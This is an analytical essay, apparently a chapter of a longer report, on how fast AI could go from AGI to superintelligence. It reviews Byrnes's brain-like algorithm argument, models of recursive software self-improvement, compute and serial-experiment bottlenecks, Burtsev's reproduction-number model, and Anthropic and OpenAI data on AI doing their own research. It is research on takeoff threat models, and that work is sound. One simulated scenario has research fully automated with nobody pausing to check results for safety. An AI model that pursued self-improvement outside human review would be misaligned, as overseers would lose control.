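These measurements all cover improvements to the kinds of neural networks developers already use. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), Byrnes expects AGI to come from a very different method. He thinks language models will never build a billion-dollar company from scratch without human help. People can do this, so he concludes that a better learning algorithm must exist. He believes it is mainly in the cortex, which has a fairly uniform structure, and argues that it can't be too complicated because the instructions for building a brain fit into a small genome.

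Byrnes guesses that AGI based on such an algorithm would need only about one consumer gaming chip to think at human speed. Training it from scratch might take a thousandth of the compute that developers were using for language models in 2022. He expects there to be enough chips to run hundreds of millions of copies by the time someone discovers the method. Once the method began to show promise, developers might need between zero and 30 person-years of research to reach superintelligence. He thinks two years or less would pass between the method seeming irrelevant to AGI and its producing superintelligence. This is an extreme version of Shulman and Sandberg's late-software case, and the takeoff would be abrupt even if AI did none of the research.

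The hardware part of Byrnes's claim looks plausible, if perhaps optimistic. His earlier essay *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* treats the brain's computation as an upper limit on what AGI needs. One H100 chip can do about as much computation as the brain, by Carlsmith's central estimate. Epoch AI's figures for OpenAI imply that the world had the equivalent of 11 to 17 million H100s at the end of 2025, enough to run that many copies of a brain-sized AGI. Hundreds of millions of copies could run only if each needed less than a tenth as much computation, or if developers also used gaming chips and other processors.

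At 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, a brain performs about 10²⁴ FLOP in 30 years. *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom*, an essay by a critic of abrupt-takeoff scenarios, puts the figure between 10²³ and 10²⁵ and predicts that AGI will need about as much training compute as GPT-4. xAI used 50 times the upper figure to train Grok 4. If either writer is right, the largest developers already have enough hardware to train AGI but lack the method. The writers disagree about whether a small group could also train it. The critic also objects that a brain moves about one byte of data for every operation, while graphics chips can perform arithmetic 100 to 1,000 times faster than they can move data. A chip that matches the brain in arithmetic might therefore be much too slow if the brain's method needs equally fast memory.

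Byrnes also responds to the objection, which he associates with Christiano, that somebody would already have found such a valuable method if it existed. He admits that sudden breakthroughs in profitable technologies are rare, but gives wheels on suitcases as an example of a simple idea people could have had much earlier. He also mentions the Riemann hypothesis, which had resisted proof despite a million-dollar prize. AI has since proved a generalised version, in the computer-checked proof that Kelly and colleagues cite. This fits his point that a solution can exist long before anyone finds it, but it counts against his prediction that language models will remain ordinary research tools, like programming libraries. If AI can solve problems of that difficulty, it might also discover the brain-like method. Byrnes considers this unlikely, and says it wouldn't much affect his concerns about what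 happens afterwards.

Another objection is that early versions of the new method would be weak, so developers would use extra speed and copies to compensate, and progress would be gradual. Byrnes replies that this would require something to hold the method back for years after it started to look impressive, and he can't think what. Work by Gundlach and colleagues suggests one possibility. If the new method were only slightly better in small experiments, researchers might need expensive training runs to recognise its value and more of them to improve it. Byrnes later argued that language models have needed so many successive improvements because they rely heavily on data and compute, which a brain-like system would not.

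Byrnes cites the comparison between LSTMs and transformers as evidence that a new algorithm can have a completely different relationship between compute and performance. But the transformer's advantage was smallest on small computers, where he expects the next method to be astonishingly good. A brain-like algorithm might behave differently, but no change in language-model design has done so.

The most useful evidence would be a system that learned an unfamiliar subject from about as much material as a person needs, using a few chips and without imitating a larger model. Patel (2026), in *The sample efficiency black hole*, doubts that AI has become much better at learning from less data, and thinks developers have mostly supplied more and better data instead. His account fits Byrnes's claim that an important algorithm is missing, but gives no sign that anyone is close to finding it.

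Researchers could also repeat the experiments of Gundlach and colleagues, and of Patel and Han, with each new method. It would become more plausible that better software could make small hardware much more capable if efficiency in small training runs suddenly began to improve much faster than 1.57-fold a year, and less plausible if the gains continued to appear mainly in large runs. A language model that built a billion-dollar company on its own would refute Byrnes's claim about the limits of such models, though a method that needs less hardware might still exist. The absence of a promising brain-like system today is weak evidence either way, because Byrnes expects the method to look unimpressive until at most two years before superintelligence.

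## Self-improvement with hardware held fixed

People did most of the research behind the efficiency gains described so far. If AI did this research instead, each gain would let the same chips run more AI researchers or better ones, which would then improve the software further. This loop could continue without any new chips. If it were strong enough, an AGI that at first barely fit on its developer's hardware would soon become so efficient that many copies could run on the same hardware. This would remove the main reason to expect early AGI to spread slowly.

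Yudkowsky argued in 2008 that such a loop is unlikely to run smoothly. Either each improvement yields less than the last and the process soon dies out, or each yields more and it explodes. Steady progress would require returns to diminish within a narrow range of rates, which he called the "soft takeoff keyhole".

Yudkowsky was right that exactly exponential growth needs an exact balance, but growth that misses this balance doesn't have to halt or explode. Suppose a system has to become four times as capable before it improves itself twice as fast. Its percentage growth keeps falling, but its capability still grows with the square of time, so waiting ten times as long makes it a hundred times as capable. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026) describes a faster-than-exponential case in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, where AI researchers become slightly more productive as their numbers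 grow. The percentage growth rate then rises forever, but capability remains finite at every date.

### When the loop speeds up

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson illustrate the balance with a toy example in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). One AI writes one research paper a month, and every two papers double the software's efficiency. After two months, the same hardware can run two AIs.

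If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that takes 18, the three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, so progress slows. If the number of papers needed rises by only half each time, the doublings take 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months, and the toy example reaches infinity after eight months. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but progress speeds up if each doubling takes less than twice as much work as the one before, because the workforce doubles each time.

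Chan and colleagues use a more general equation, which economists developed to study innovation:

dA/dt = A^(1 − β) × E^λ

- *A* is the quality of the AI software, such as how efficiently it uses compute.
- *t* is time, so dA/dt is the rate at which the software improves.
- *E* is research labour, measured as an effective number of researchers.
- *λ* (lambda) reflects how much it helps to add researchers. If it is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If it is lower, they partly duplicate one another's work.
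- *β* (beta) reflects how quickly ideas get harder to find. If it is above zero, a fixed number of researchers achieves a smaller percentage improvement each year.

When AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, doubling the software's efficiency doubles the number of researchers that the chips can run. This means that *E* = *kA*, where *k* is a constant. Substituting this into the equation gives

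dA/dt = k^λ × A^(1 + λ − β)

Dividing both sides by *A* gives the proportional growth rate:

(dA/dt) ÷ A = k^λ × A^(λ − β)

The growth rate rises as the software improves if *λ* is greater than *β*, which means that the returns to research effort, *r* = *λ*/*β*, are above 1. Software doubles in quality *r* times for each doubling of cumulative research effort. In the toy example, *r* is about 0.6 when progress slows and 1.7 when it speeds up.

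Chan and colleagues then use *λ* = 1.40 and *β* = 1.01, which are averages from three areas of AI research. Each time the software doubles in quality, the growth rate is multiplied by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, so the next doubling takes 76% as long. Progress becomes ten times as fast after about 8.5 doublings. They round this up to nine and start from the recent doubling time of 4.5 months:

4.5 × (1 + 0.76 + 0.76² + … + 0.76⁸) ≈ 17 months

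By then, a year's worth of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

The 17-month estimate depends on *λ* and the starting pace of progress as well as *r*. A *λ* of 1.40 implies that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, but Ord says *λ* is at most 1 in the standard theory. If *λ* were 0.6 and *r* stayed the same, each doubling would take 89% as long as the last. Progress would then take 20 doublings, or about 37 months, to become ten times as fast. On the other hand, the calculation starts at today's pace, even though a huge automated workforce has just started work. If full automation immediately made software progress eight times as fast, the 17 months would shrink to about two.

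The assumption that *E* rises in proportion to *A* also matters. It is reasonable if *A* measures how efficiently the AI uses compute when it runs, but researchers have estimated *r* from training efficiency. By the earlier rule of thumb for model size, a fourfold gain in training efficiency only halves the compute needed to run a copy. The number of copies would then grow with the square root of *A*, and *r* would have to exceed 2 for progress to accelerate.

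Developers can also use more efficient training to build a better model instead of a cheaper one. The effective number of researchers then depends on how many ordinary researchers a better model is worth. Chan and colleagues assume that the effective number still rises in proportion to *A*, but acknowledge that this may be questionable.

### What past research suggests about r

To estimate *r*, researchers compare how fast software has improved with how fast the number of people working on it has grown. In a very rough example, Eth and Davidson note that the typical algorithm for large problems improved by about 28% a year over several decades, while the number of American programmers and computer science graduates grew by about 7%. Dividing one by the other gives an *r* of 4. They also list more careful estimates by Epoch AI:

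| Area | Central estimate of *r* |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming (a method for planning problems) | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning, judged by the data it needs | 1.6 |
| Solving logic problems | 3.5 |

The image-recognition estimate has a 90% range of 0.8 to 2.4. More recently, Ho and Whitfill, in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimated *r* for three areas of AI research. Their central estimates lie between 1.2 and 1.9, with 90% intervals of 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21. Only the third interval lies entirely above 1, so the evidence from the other two areas does not rule out a loop that slows down.

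Part of the uncertainty comes from how Ho and Whitfill count researchers. They use the number of people who published papers in each area, which leaves out anyone in a neighbouring field whose ideas helped. The estimate will be wrong if that field grew at a different rate. They think the whole debate rests on weaker data than most people realise, and that experiments would be the best way to improve the data.

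The historical estimates may also be too high because compute was growing quickly throughout the period. If software doubled in efficiency three times while research effort doubled twice, the estimated *r* would be 1.5. But if one of those three doublings was possible only because researchers had bigger computers, *r* for the researchers' own work was 1, and a loop on fixed hardware wouldn't accelerate. The transformer is an example of such an improvement, because its savings are larger at larger scales. With a fixed stock of chips, researchers would eventually run out of these improvements, and they would have no extra compute for experiments.

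Other omissions could make the estimates too low. Most exclude improvements that developers make after the main training run, such as teaching a model to use tools. Eth and Davidson put *r* at roughly 1 to 4 after allowing for these and for better capabilities, then cut the range to about 0.5 to 2 because hardware would be fixed.

A little over four months later, Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) went through the adjustments one at a time:

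| Adjustment | *r* afterwards |
|---|---|
| Starting point: efficiency of training image-recognition models | 1.4 |
| Efficient training also allows more capable models | 2.8 |
| Developers improve models after the main training run | 4 |
| Compute for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers get no larger scales of hardware to work with | 1.7 |
| Earlier progress has already used up easier improvements | 1.2 |

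The upward and downward adjustments nearly cancel, so the result is close to the starting point. All of them involve judgement, and the first is especially important. It assumes that using a twofold gain in training efficiency to build a better model is worth two doublings in the number of copies. Small machine-learning experiments suggest 1.7 doublings, and studies of human productivity suggest 2.5. If the right figure were 1, the final *r* would be 0.6 and the loop would slow down. The study's range for *r* is 0.4 to 3.6, which gives a chance of about 60% that progress at first accelerates.

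### How much progress could fit into a year

Forethought used this range to simulate what happens after a company fully automates its AI research. In the scenario, 30 AIs replace each human researcher. Each is as capable as that researcher but thinks 30 times as fast, so research labour increases 900-fold. The company's compute stays constant, and nobody pauses to check the results for safety.

The extra labour makes software progress between 2 and 32 times as fast at first, with a median of 8. This estimate is lower than most of the study's evidence suggests, partly because weaker AI systems would already have made some of the easier improvements. Five AI researchers' answers implied a tenfold speed-up of software progress when they were asked directly, and a 28-fold speed-up when they were asked about each source of improvement separately.

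After the initial jump, *r* determines whether progress gets faster or slower. The study assumes that *r* falls steadily as software improves and reaches zero when no further improvement is possible. It places that limit between 6 and 16 orders of magnitude above the first fully automated system. Part of this range comes from comparing the 10²⁸ FLOP that the study supposes it takes to train the AI with the about 10²⁴ FLOP of brain activity that a person learns from by adulthood. The rest comes from guesses about how far AI could surpass human learning, for instance by using better data, which the study calls a massive remaining uncertainty.

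The results, rounded to one significant figure, are:

| Progress at the recent pace | Chance it fits into a year | Chance it fits into four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | 60% | 40% |
| At least 10 years | 20% | 10% |

A year of progress here includes gains from both software and growing compute, which the study treats as equally important. Fitting three years of progress into one using software alone therefore takes six years' worth of software progress. The median initial jump would provide eight years' worth even if progress never accelerated further. The 60% forecast depends heavily on how much abundant labour helps at the start, so someone who thinks *r* is slightly below 1 could still accept it. The ten-year forecast is much less likely because it usually requires progress to keep accelerating for some time.

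Eth and Davidson give an example in which software improves quickly even though each doubling takes longer than the last. If the first doubling takes 30 days and *r* is 0.7, the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. That is a 32-fold improvement in 300 days, perhaps comparable to the recent yearly pace of AI progress from all sources, but it would start from AI that can already do all AI research. If *r* were 3, the four doublings after the first would take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days.

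A software explosion could quickly make scarce hardware effectively abundant. Three years of progress at the recent pace would increase effective compute about 1,000-fold. If a developer used all of that gain to reduce the compute each copy needs, the same chips might run 30 to 1,000 times as many copies. With affordable compute doubling every two years, software would have to arrive ten to twenty years late to get as much headroom from hardware growth. Whether hardware or software came first would then affect takeoff for only about a year.

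### The time between rounds

In the equation, every improvement strengthens the workforce immediately. In practice, a better training method does so only after someone trains a new model with it, and large training runs can take three months or more.

Ord calls the time for one trip round the loop the generation time. He compares the process to feedback between a microphone and a loudspeaker. If they are 30 metres apart, sound takes about a tenth of a second to travel between them, so the volume rises in steps of that length. In AI research, some steps take months.

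If the generation time can't fall below some minimum, only a limited number of rounds fit into any period. If each round doubles the software's efficiency, three-month rounds give a 16-fold gain in a year, and one-month rounds give a 4,096-fold gain. Growth could be faster than exponential if each round brought a bigger improvement than the last, but capability could never become infinite by a fixed date, because that would require the rounds to keep getting shorter. In a toy model by the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff, rounds take two years, then one year, then six months, and so on, so infinitely many fit into four years.

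The minimum length of a round also affects how fast AI progress could become, which matters even though hardly anyone expects infinite capability. Ord considers it plausible that growth would accelerate while automation shortened the rounds, then become a very fast exponential once they could get no shorter, and finally level off near some limit. That path would pass through Yudkowsky's keyhole without a finely tuned law of diminishing returns.

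Eth and Davidson are more optimistic that training can keep getting faster. If efficiency improves 30-fold, a developer could make the training run three times shorter and use the remaining tenfold gain to train a better model. When Forethought added this trade-off to its simulation, the chance of fitting three years of progress into one changed by only a percentage point. But the simulation sets no minimum length for a training run.

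Some rounds of self-improvement don't involve training. An AI can rewrite the program that gives it tools and divides up its work, and test the new version within seconds. Ord expects gains of this kind to run out quickly if the underlying model stays the same.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Mikhail Burtsev, 2026) models self-improvement with a reproduction number like the one used for diseases. The number compares how much an improvement in AI boosts later research with how much harder it makes the next improvement. When it is above 1, small gains grow from one development cycle to the next. If it is 2 and a cycle takes six months, these gains can double at most once every six months, however many researchers the company runs.

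### Thorstad's objections

In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad criticises the claim that self-improving AI would quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He argues that the claim depends on growth accelerating over a very wide range. He thinks such growth is so unusual that the claim needs strong evidence, and that the philosophers who have defended it haven't supplied enough.

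One of his reasons is that ideas get harder to find. Between 1971 and 2014, the number of researchers needed to sustain Moore's law rose 18-fold. The usual reply is that *β* already accounts for this. Transistor density doubled about 21 times in those years while the research workforce doubled about four times, which implies an *r* of around 5. Eth and Davidson cite 5 to 7 for computing hardware, though these figures may be too high. Ideas can therefore become much harder to find while *r* stays well above 1. Chip research didn't explode, because better chips didn't automatically supply more chip researchers in the way that better AI software might supply more AI researchers.

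Thorstad also argues that intelligence may grow much more slowly than the things that produce it. Exponential growth in computing power has often brought only steady gains in performance, as with chess ratings. Ord points out that chess ratings are logarithmic, so a steady rise in rating is an exponential rise in the odds of beating a given opponent. The same progress can look linear or exponential, depending on the scale. This weakens Thorstad's argument, but it also weakens claims of explosive growth that rely on a convenient scale. A model's time horizon, for instance, could become infinite just because the model never failed at the kinds of task in the test. A better scale for the self-improvement loop would measure how much more AI research each new system can do.

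Bottlenecks are harder to dismiss. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) considers a training process with two parts, only one of which AI can improve. If each part accounts for half the cost, making one free only doubles overall efficiency. AI progress could speed up for a while and then stall until AI learned to improve the other part too. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has good data on which research tasks will be hard to automate. They cite theoretical work by Davidson and others in which fast enough automation of both software and hardware research overcomes such bottlenecks, but that case doesn't hold hardware fixed.

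The loop might also improve only some abilities. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow skills that help with AI research from the broad ones that matter to the rest of the economy. AI could become extremely good at making training more efficient without improving as quickly at work that is hard to check. The company developing it would then have an explosion in software efficiency, while people outside the company would see a much slower takeoff.

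Thorstad's criticism is strongest against confident predictions of growth over many orders of magnitude. It is weaker against Forethought's forecast of three years of progress in one year, which allows for diminishing returns and a limit on how good software can get. But the evidence on *r* is too weak to show that progress would accelerate.

### How closed the loop is now

AI companies have begun to publish measurements of how much of their research AI does. According to Anthropic's September 2026 figures, which Chan and colleagues cite, AI completed 1% of research and development work with only high-level human supervision in March and 26% in August. Anthropic had earlier reported that AI's share of the company's approved code rose from a few per cent in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026.

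OpenAI's measurements suggest a similar change. The median researcher's daily spending on AI at the company rose from almost nothing in February to about $150 in June and $600 in late August, according to a chart described by the programmer Simon Willison (2026). Willison guesses that the steep rise began when staff gained access to the model that became GPT-6 Astra. In July, OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used to run coding AI internally had grown 100-fold in six months.

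These figures describe how much the companies use AI, which is easier to measure than how much it speeds up their research. If AI does 26% of the work and people spend all the time they save on the other 74%, they get only about 1.35 times as much done. The actual gain could be larger if AI also does work nobody would otherwise have had time for, or smaller if people have to check and correct its work. Chan and colleagues note that GPT-6 still fails some of OpenAI's debugging problems that experienced researchers can solve in hours or days.

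Other measures of productivity give different results. Cunningham and colleagues report that technical workers in a METR survey estimated their productivity gain at 1.4- to 2-fold, while Anthropic staff using Claude Mythos Preview estimated theirs at about fourfold. The code added per Anthropic engineer per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026, but research output probably rose less.

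Cunningham and colleagues used the available data to estimate whether the loop could already sustain itself. In their terms, a self-sustaining acceleration is one that continues without any growth in human labour, compute or other outside inputs. It requires

return to research × effect of AI capability on research × effect of software on AI capability > 1

They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, and fill in the three terms as follows:

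- Research effort and software efficiency have both roughly tripled each year, so the return to research is about 1.
- Making software 2.7 times as efficient raises the index by about 6.5 points.
- One more point on the index must therefore raise research productivity by about 15% for the product to reach 1, because 1 ÷ 6.5 ≈ 0.15.

They estimate from engineers' reports that each point has raised productivity by about 9% since coding agents arrived. The product is then about 0.6, so the loop isn't self-sustaining, but it could still matter a great deal. If an improvement leads to a second one 0.6 times as large, a third 0.36 times as large, and so on, the total gain is eventually about 2.5 times the original.

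The uncertainty about software progress is large enough to close the gap between 9% and 15%. If efficiency has been rising sixfold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimated, instead of threefold, the return to research is about 1.6 and the threshold falls to 9%. OpenAI's 100-fold increase in AI use suggests a higher threshold, because faster growth in research effort implies a lower return on it. Cunningham and colleagues call their own calculation rough and say that the effect of AI on research seems to be strengthening. In a note published by METR (2026), two of them add that they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

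The pace of AI progress alone doesn't show whether the self-improvement loop can sustain itself. As Burtsev points out, more spending and more researchers could make progress very fast while the loop remained too weak to sustain itself. The loop could also become self-sustaining well before anyone noticed an acceleration. He adds that companies learn from one another, so the industry as a whole might reach that point before any single company did.

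Better evidence would come from inside the companies. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on how much leading developers spend on running AI for research, compared with what they spend on people and experiments. They propose randomised trials to measure how much a more capable model raises researchers' productivity. If companies repeated such a trial with each new model, outsiders could see whether the gain per point was approaching the threshold.

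## When a shortage of computing slows self-improvement

In a self-improvement loop, AIs can do the research themselves, but they also need chips to test their ideas. Testing a better way to train a model usually requires training several small models, with and without the change, and comparing them. If the stock of hardware is fixed, using more chips for these tests leaves fewer to run the AIs doing the research.

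Suppose a company reserves 1,000 chips for experiments, and each experiment occupies ten of them for a week. The company can run 100 experiments a week, so each of its 50 researchers can run two. If AI increases the workforce to 50,000, each researcher gets one experiment about every ten years. The larger workforce would still achieve more, because it could think harder about which experiments to run and learn more from each result. Jaffe and Sherburn found that the best AI model already needs less than half as much computing time as human experts to get equally good results. But there must be some limit to how far careful thought can replace experiments.

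### How well labour can replace chips

Economists describe how easily one input can replace another with a number called the elasticity of substitution, usually written σ (sigma). It appears in a standard formula for combining inputs, the CES (constant elasticity of substitution) production function. With equal weights on compute *K* and labour *L*, the formula is

research effort = (½*K*^ρ + ½*L*^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

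Start with one unit of each input, which gives a research effort of 1, and then add labour while compute stays fixed. If σ is 0.5, ρ is −1. The labour term, *L*^(−1), shrinks towards zero as *L* grows, and research effort approaches (½)^(−1), or 2. An unlimited number of researchers would only double it. For any σ below 1, the ceiling is

2^(σ/(1 − σ))

If σ is 5/6, or about 0.83, the ceiling is 2⁵, or 32. There is no ceiling if σ is 1 or more. (At exactly 1, the formula turns into the square root of *K* × *L*.)

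| Labour multiplied by | σ = 0.5 | σ ≈ 0.83 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.8 | 2.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 100 | 2.0 | 6.0 | 10 | 30 |
| 1,000 | 2.0 | 10 | 32 | 270 |
| 1 million | 2.0 | 24 | 1,000 | 250,000 |
| Unlimited | 2 | 32 | No ceiling | No ceiling |

With ten times as much labour, the best and worst cases differ by little more than a factor of two. A company could therefore get useful gains from AI labour for some time without learning whether those gains have a ceiling. The ceiling also depends on the weight given to compute. At σ = 0.5, it would be 10 if that weight were one tenth instead of a half.

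In its simulation, Forethought assumed that 900 times as much research labour would at first make software progress 2 to 32 times as fast, with a median of 8. With equal weights and no other obstacles, a speed of 2 corresponds to σ of about 0.5, 8 to about 0.8 and 32 to about 1. Forethought did not derive its range this way, but the comparison shows that its forecast already includes a severe bottleneck of some kind. At σ = 0.8, a second 900-fold increase in labour would raise the speed only from 8 to 14 times the original.

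Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, put the CES formula into the equation for self-improvement. The result depends on σ:

- If σ is above 1, the earlier condition applies, and progress accelerates if the returns to research effort, *r*, are above 1.
- If σ is exactly 1, *r* multiplied by labour's weight must be above 1. With equal weights, *r* would have to be above 2, which is higher than most estimates.
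- If σ is below 1, research effort approaches its ceiling. Progress can then keep accelerating only if each improvement makes the next one easier to find. In that case a fixed team of humans could cause an explosion without any help from AI, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

A ceiling rules out endless acceleration but still allows a large speedup. If σ is 0.83, a big enough workforce could speed up research by a factor of up to 32 until ideas became much harder to find.

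### What AI companies' spending suggests

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from the choices of four developers: DeepMind from 2014 to 2024, OpenAI from 2016, Anthropic from 2022 and DeepSeek from 2023. Over those years, compute became far cheaper relative to salaries. If compute can easily replace staff, companies should have bought much more compute per employee. When salaries double relative to the price of compute, a company doubles its compute per employee if σ is 1 and leaves it unchanged if σ is 0.

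Their main estimate was 2.58, which means such a doubling leads a company to buy six times as much compute per employee. On this evidence, compute and labour can easily replace each other, and a shortage of chips wouldn't stop a software explosion.

They then tried a version in which experiments must grow in proportion to the largest models a company trains. Compute was getting cheaper, but training runs grew so quickly that each experiment became more expensive relative to salaries. Companies nevertheless spent a rising share of their money on compute, which suggests that staff were a poor substitute for experiments. The estimate of σ fell to −0.10. A negative value makes no sense in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing unless the number of experiments grows with them.

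| Estimate of σ | Using raw compute | Using near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Main result | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| Only 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Only DeepMind | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Compute prices calculated differently | 0.89 | −0.13 |

The estimate of 0.89 is the only raw-compute figure below 1, although Whitfill and Wu describe it as qualitatively similar to the others. In an online discussion, Whitfill gave a reason to expect a lower figure. If better algorithms also make research compute go further, the main estimate understates how quickly compute has been getting cheaper. Still, with equal weights, a σ of 0.89 would put the ceiling above 250-fold, which is practically the same as having no ceiling.

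The data are weak. Whitfill and Wu had fewer than 30 yearly observations and estimated many of the salaries. They also had no yearly figures for research compute, so they relied on a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company in every year. In the second version, this amounts to assuming that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed, and they warn that the estimate could be badly wrong as a result. If the first version were correct, accounting for the size of training runs shouldn't change the answer, but doing so reverses it.

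The disagreement is mainly about whether researchers can learn what they need from small experiments. Chan and colleagues consider this unsettled, because small experiments may reveal little about what works at ever larger scales, but researchers can already extrapolate from very small models and may learn to do it better. The transformer is some reason to worry about relying on small experiments, because its advantage over the older LSTM grew with the size of the training run.

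If researchers can predict the results of a full-sized experiment from one a thousandth as large, they can run a thousand times as many. As Whitfill and Wu point out, this doesn't change their conclusion if the ratio stays constant, because fixed hardware still allows only a fixed number of experiments. But AI researchers who kept getting better at extrapolating from small experiments could run more and more useful ones without any new chips.

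Tom Davidson's work on the software explosion treats the shortage of experimental compute as slowing progress without setting a fixed ceiling. In Forethought's adjustments to *r*, described earlier, *r* falls from 4 to 3 when compute for experiments stops growing. *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) allows for such limits and still gives about a 50% chance that the software loop could sustain accelerating progress by itself, leaving aside human obstacles such as regulation. The other 50% includes the possibility that ideas get harder to find too quickly, so it isn't an estimate of the chance that compute is the obstacle. If σ is well below 1, lowering *r* by a quarter is too small a correction, because the loop would eventually reach a ceiling however high *r* was.

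### Burtsev's four scenarios

Burtsev's model separates the strength of the self-improvement loop from the hardware needed to run the systems it produces. It has four main ingredients:

- Recursive gain is how much a small improvement in AI could raise the productivity of later research.
- Closure is the fraction of that gain, between 0 and 1, that survives review, testing and training and ends up in the next system.
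- Hardening is how quickly further progress becomes more difficult as AI improves.
- Delay is the time between an improvement and its effect on research.

The first three determine the reproduction number:

reproduction number = gain × closure ÷ hardening

As before, small improvements grow when the number is above 1, at a pace limited by the delay.

Burtsev measures capability on a scale from 0, today's AI, to 1, the limit of current methods, with AGI at 0.5 and superintelligence at 0.8. Without feedback, AGI arrives in 24 years, or about 2050, roughly in line with recent surveys of experts. Closure starts at 0.5 and rises towards 1. Hardening starts at 2, reaches 4 at AGI and 10 at superintelligence, and keeps rising as AI approaches the limit. The delay is six months in every scenario, so the scenarios differ only in gain.

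| Scenario | Gain | Highest reproduction number | Years until AGI | Years from AGI to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 0 | 0 | 24 | 72 |
| Smooth scaling | 0.5 | 0.2 | 21 | 53 |
| Weak amplification | 3 | 1.06 | 13 | 12 |
| Transient takeoff | 6 | 2.1 | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| Rapid transition | 15 | 5.3 | 4.5 | 0.45 |

With a gain of 6, for instance, the reproduction number starts at 6 × 0.5 ÷ 2 = 1.5. It rises as closure improves, returns to about 1.5 at AGI, and falls to 0.6 by superintelligence because of hardening.

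Feedback shortens the gap between AGI and superintelligence much more than it shortens the wait for AGI. Between smooth scaling and the rapid transition, the wait shrinks about fivefold and the gap more than a hundredfold. Feedback can shorten the gap even if the loop is not self-amplifying when AGI arrives. Under weak amplification, the reproduction number falls below 1 well before AGI, yet the gap is 12 years instead of 72.

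All these dates are illustrative. Burtsev chose the gains to produce different kinds of takeoff, and he says no direct measurements yet constrain the gain, the hardening or the rise in closure. The positions of AGI and superintelligence on the scale are also arbitrary, and moving them would change the gap.

In this model, adding compute or staff speeds up research without changing the reproduction number. Burtsev illustrates the difference with groups of competing developers. In a global contest with research effort 20% above standard, AGI arrives after 9 years and superintelligence 4.5 years later. In an open research community with effort 20% below standard, AGI takes almost 10 years, but superintelligence follows in 2.8 years because the developers learn more from one another.

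Compute can still affect the loop indirectly. Burtsev lists experimental capacity among the factors that could limit closure as research volume grows, so a shortage of chips for experiments might weaken amplification. At AGI, where hardening is 4, keeping the reproduction number above 1 requires closure above 0.67 in the transient takeoff, which has a gain of 6, but only above 0.27 in the rapid transition, which has a gain of 15. If half the potential gain were lost for lack of chips to test AI's ideas, the transient takeoff would stop amplifying, but the rapid transition would continue.

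### When the hardware can't run the next system

The software for a better AI is of little use if no computer can run it. To show the effect, Burtsev assumes that superintelligence needs 100 times as much compute as AGI, and that available compute grows by about 28% a year. He then takes the weak-amplification scenario, where the software needs 12 years to get from AGI to superintelligence, and varies the headroom when the AGI software is ready:

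- With a headroom of 8, hardware never causes a delay. Compute grows 19-fold over the 12 years, which leaves about 150 times as much as AGI needed.
- With a headroom of 2, there is enough hardware for AGI but too little for superintelligence 12 years later. Compute has to grow 50-fold, which takes nearly 16 years, so superintelligence is almost four years late.
- With a headroom of 0.75, AGI itself has to wait about a year. Superintelligence then arrives 18 years after AGI, the time compute takes to grow 100-fold.

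Hardware is more likely to limit self-improvement if the software improves quickly. In the rapid transition, compute grows only about 12% between AGI and superintelligence, so avoiding any delay would require a headroom of nearly 90. With a headroom of 8, the software would be ready in under six months, but the hardware would take about ten years.

Most of that delay comes from the assumed 100-fold increase in compute. Burtsev intends this as the increase still needed after software has become more efficient, and nobody knows how large it would be. If an AI that could outthink everyone needed no more compute than AGI did, a headroom of 1 would be enough. On the other hand, research in the model continues at full speed while the hardware catches up. In practice, a company that can't run its best AI researcher can't use it to design the next one, so a shortage might delay the software as well.

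### Delays that more chips don't remove

Even a company with plenty of chips would have to wait for its training runs to finish. Chan and colleagues suggest that developers could shorten the wait by repeatedly improving the same model after its main training, or by making training more efficient, but it is unclear how much time either method could save.

Data could also run short. According to Chan and colleagues, text from the internet will grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the current pace of progress. In mathematics and programming, models can instead learn from their own attempts, because a computer can check the results. AI research shares some of this advantage, but improving AI's abilities in a field like biology might depend on slow physical experiments.

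Philip Trammell, an economist at Epoch AI, has identified another limit on how much research can happen at once. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026), he gives the example of a robot factory. Adding any number of today's engineers to the staff wouldn't double the factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find possible improvements, make the changes and test them, probably several times over.

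AI research has similar sequences. If a project requires 50 experiments, each lasting a week and depending on the result of the one before, it will take almost a year. More chips would let researchers run many such sequences at once, but only faster chips or better methods would shorten any one of them. Shulman and Sandberg used serial bottlenecks to explain why human researchers might develop AGI late. Trammell's argument applies the same idea to the AI researchers that come afterwards.

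Usual models of self-improvement include a penalty for duplicated work, but they still assume that doubling the workforce always speeds up progress by the same proportion. In Trammell's model, only so many researchers can be useful at one time, and the number depends on "parallelization technology", meaning whatever helps people or AIs divide up work and combine the results. He distinguishes three cases:

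- If this technology improves at least as quickly as the research workforce grows, the usual models still hold.
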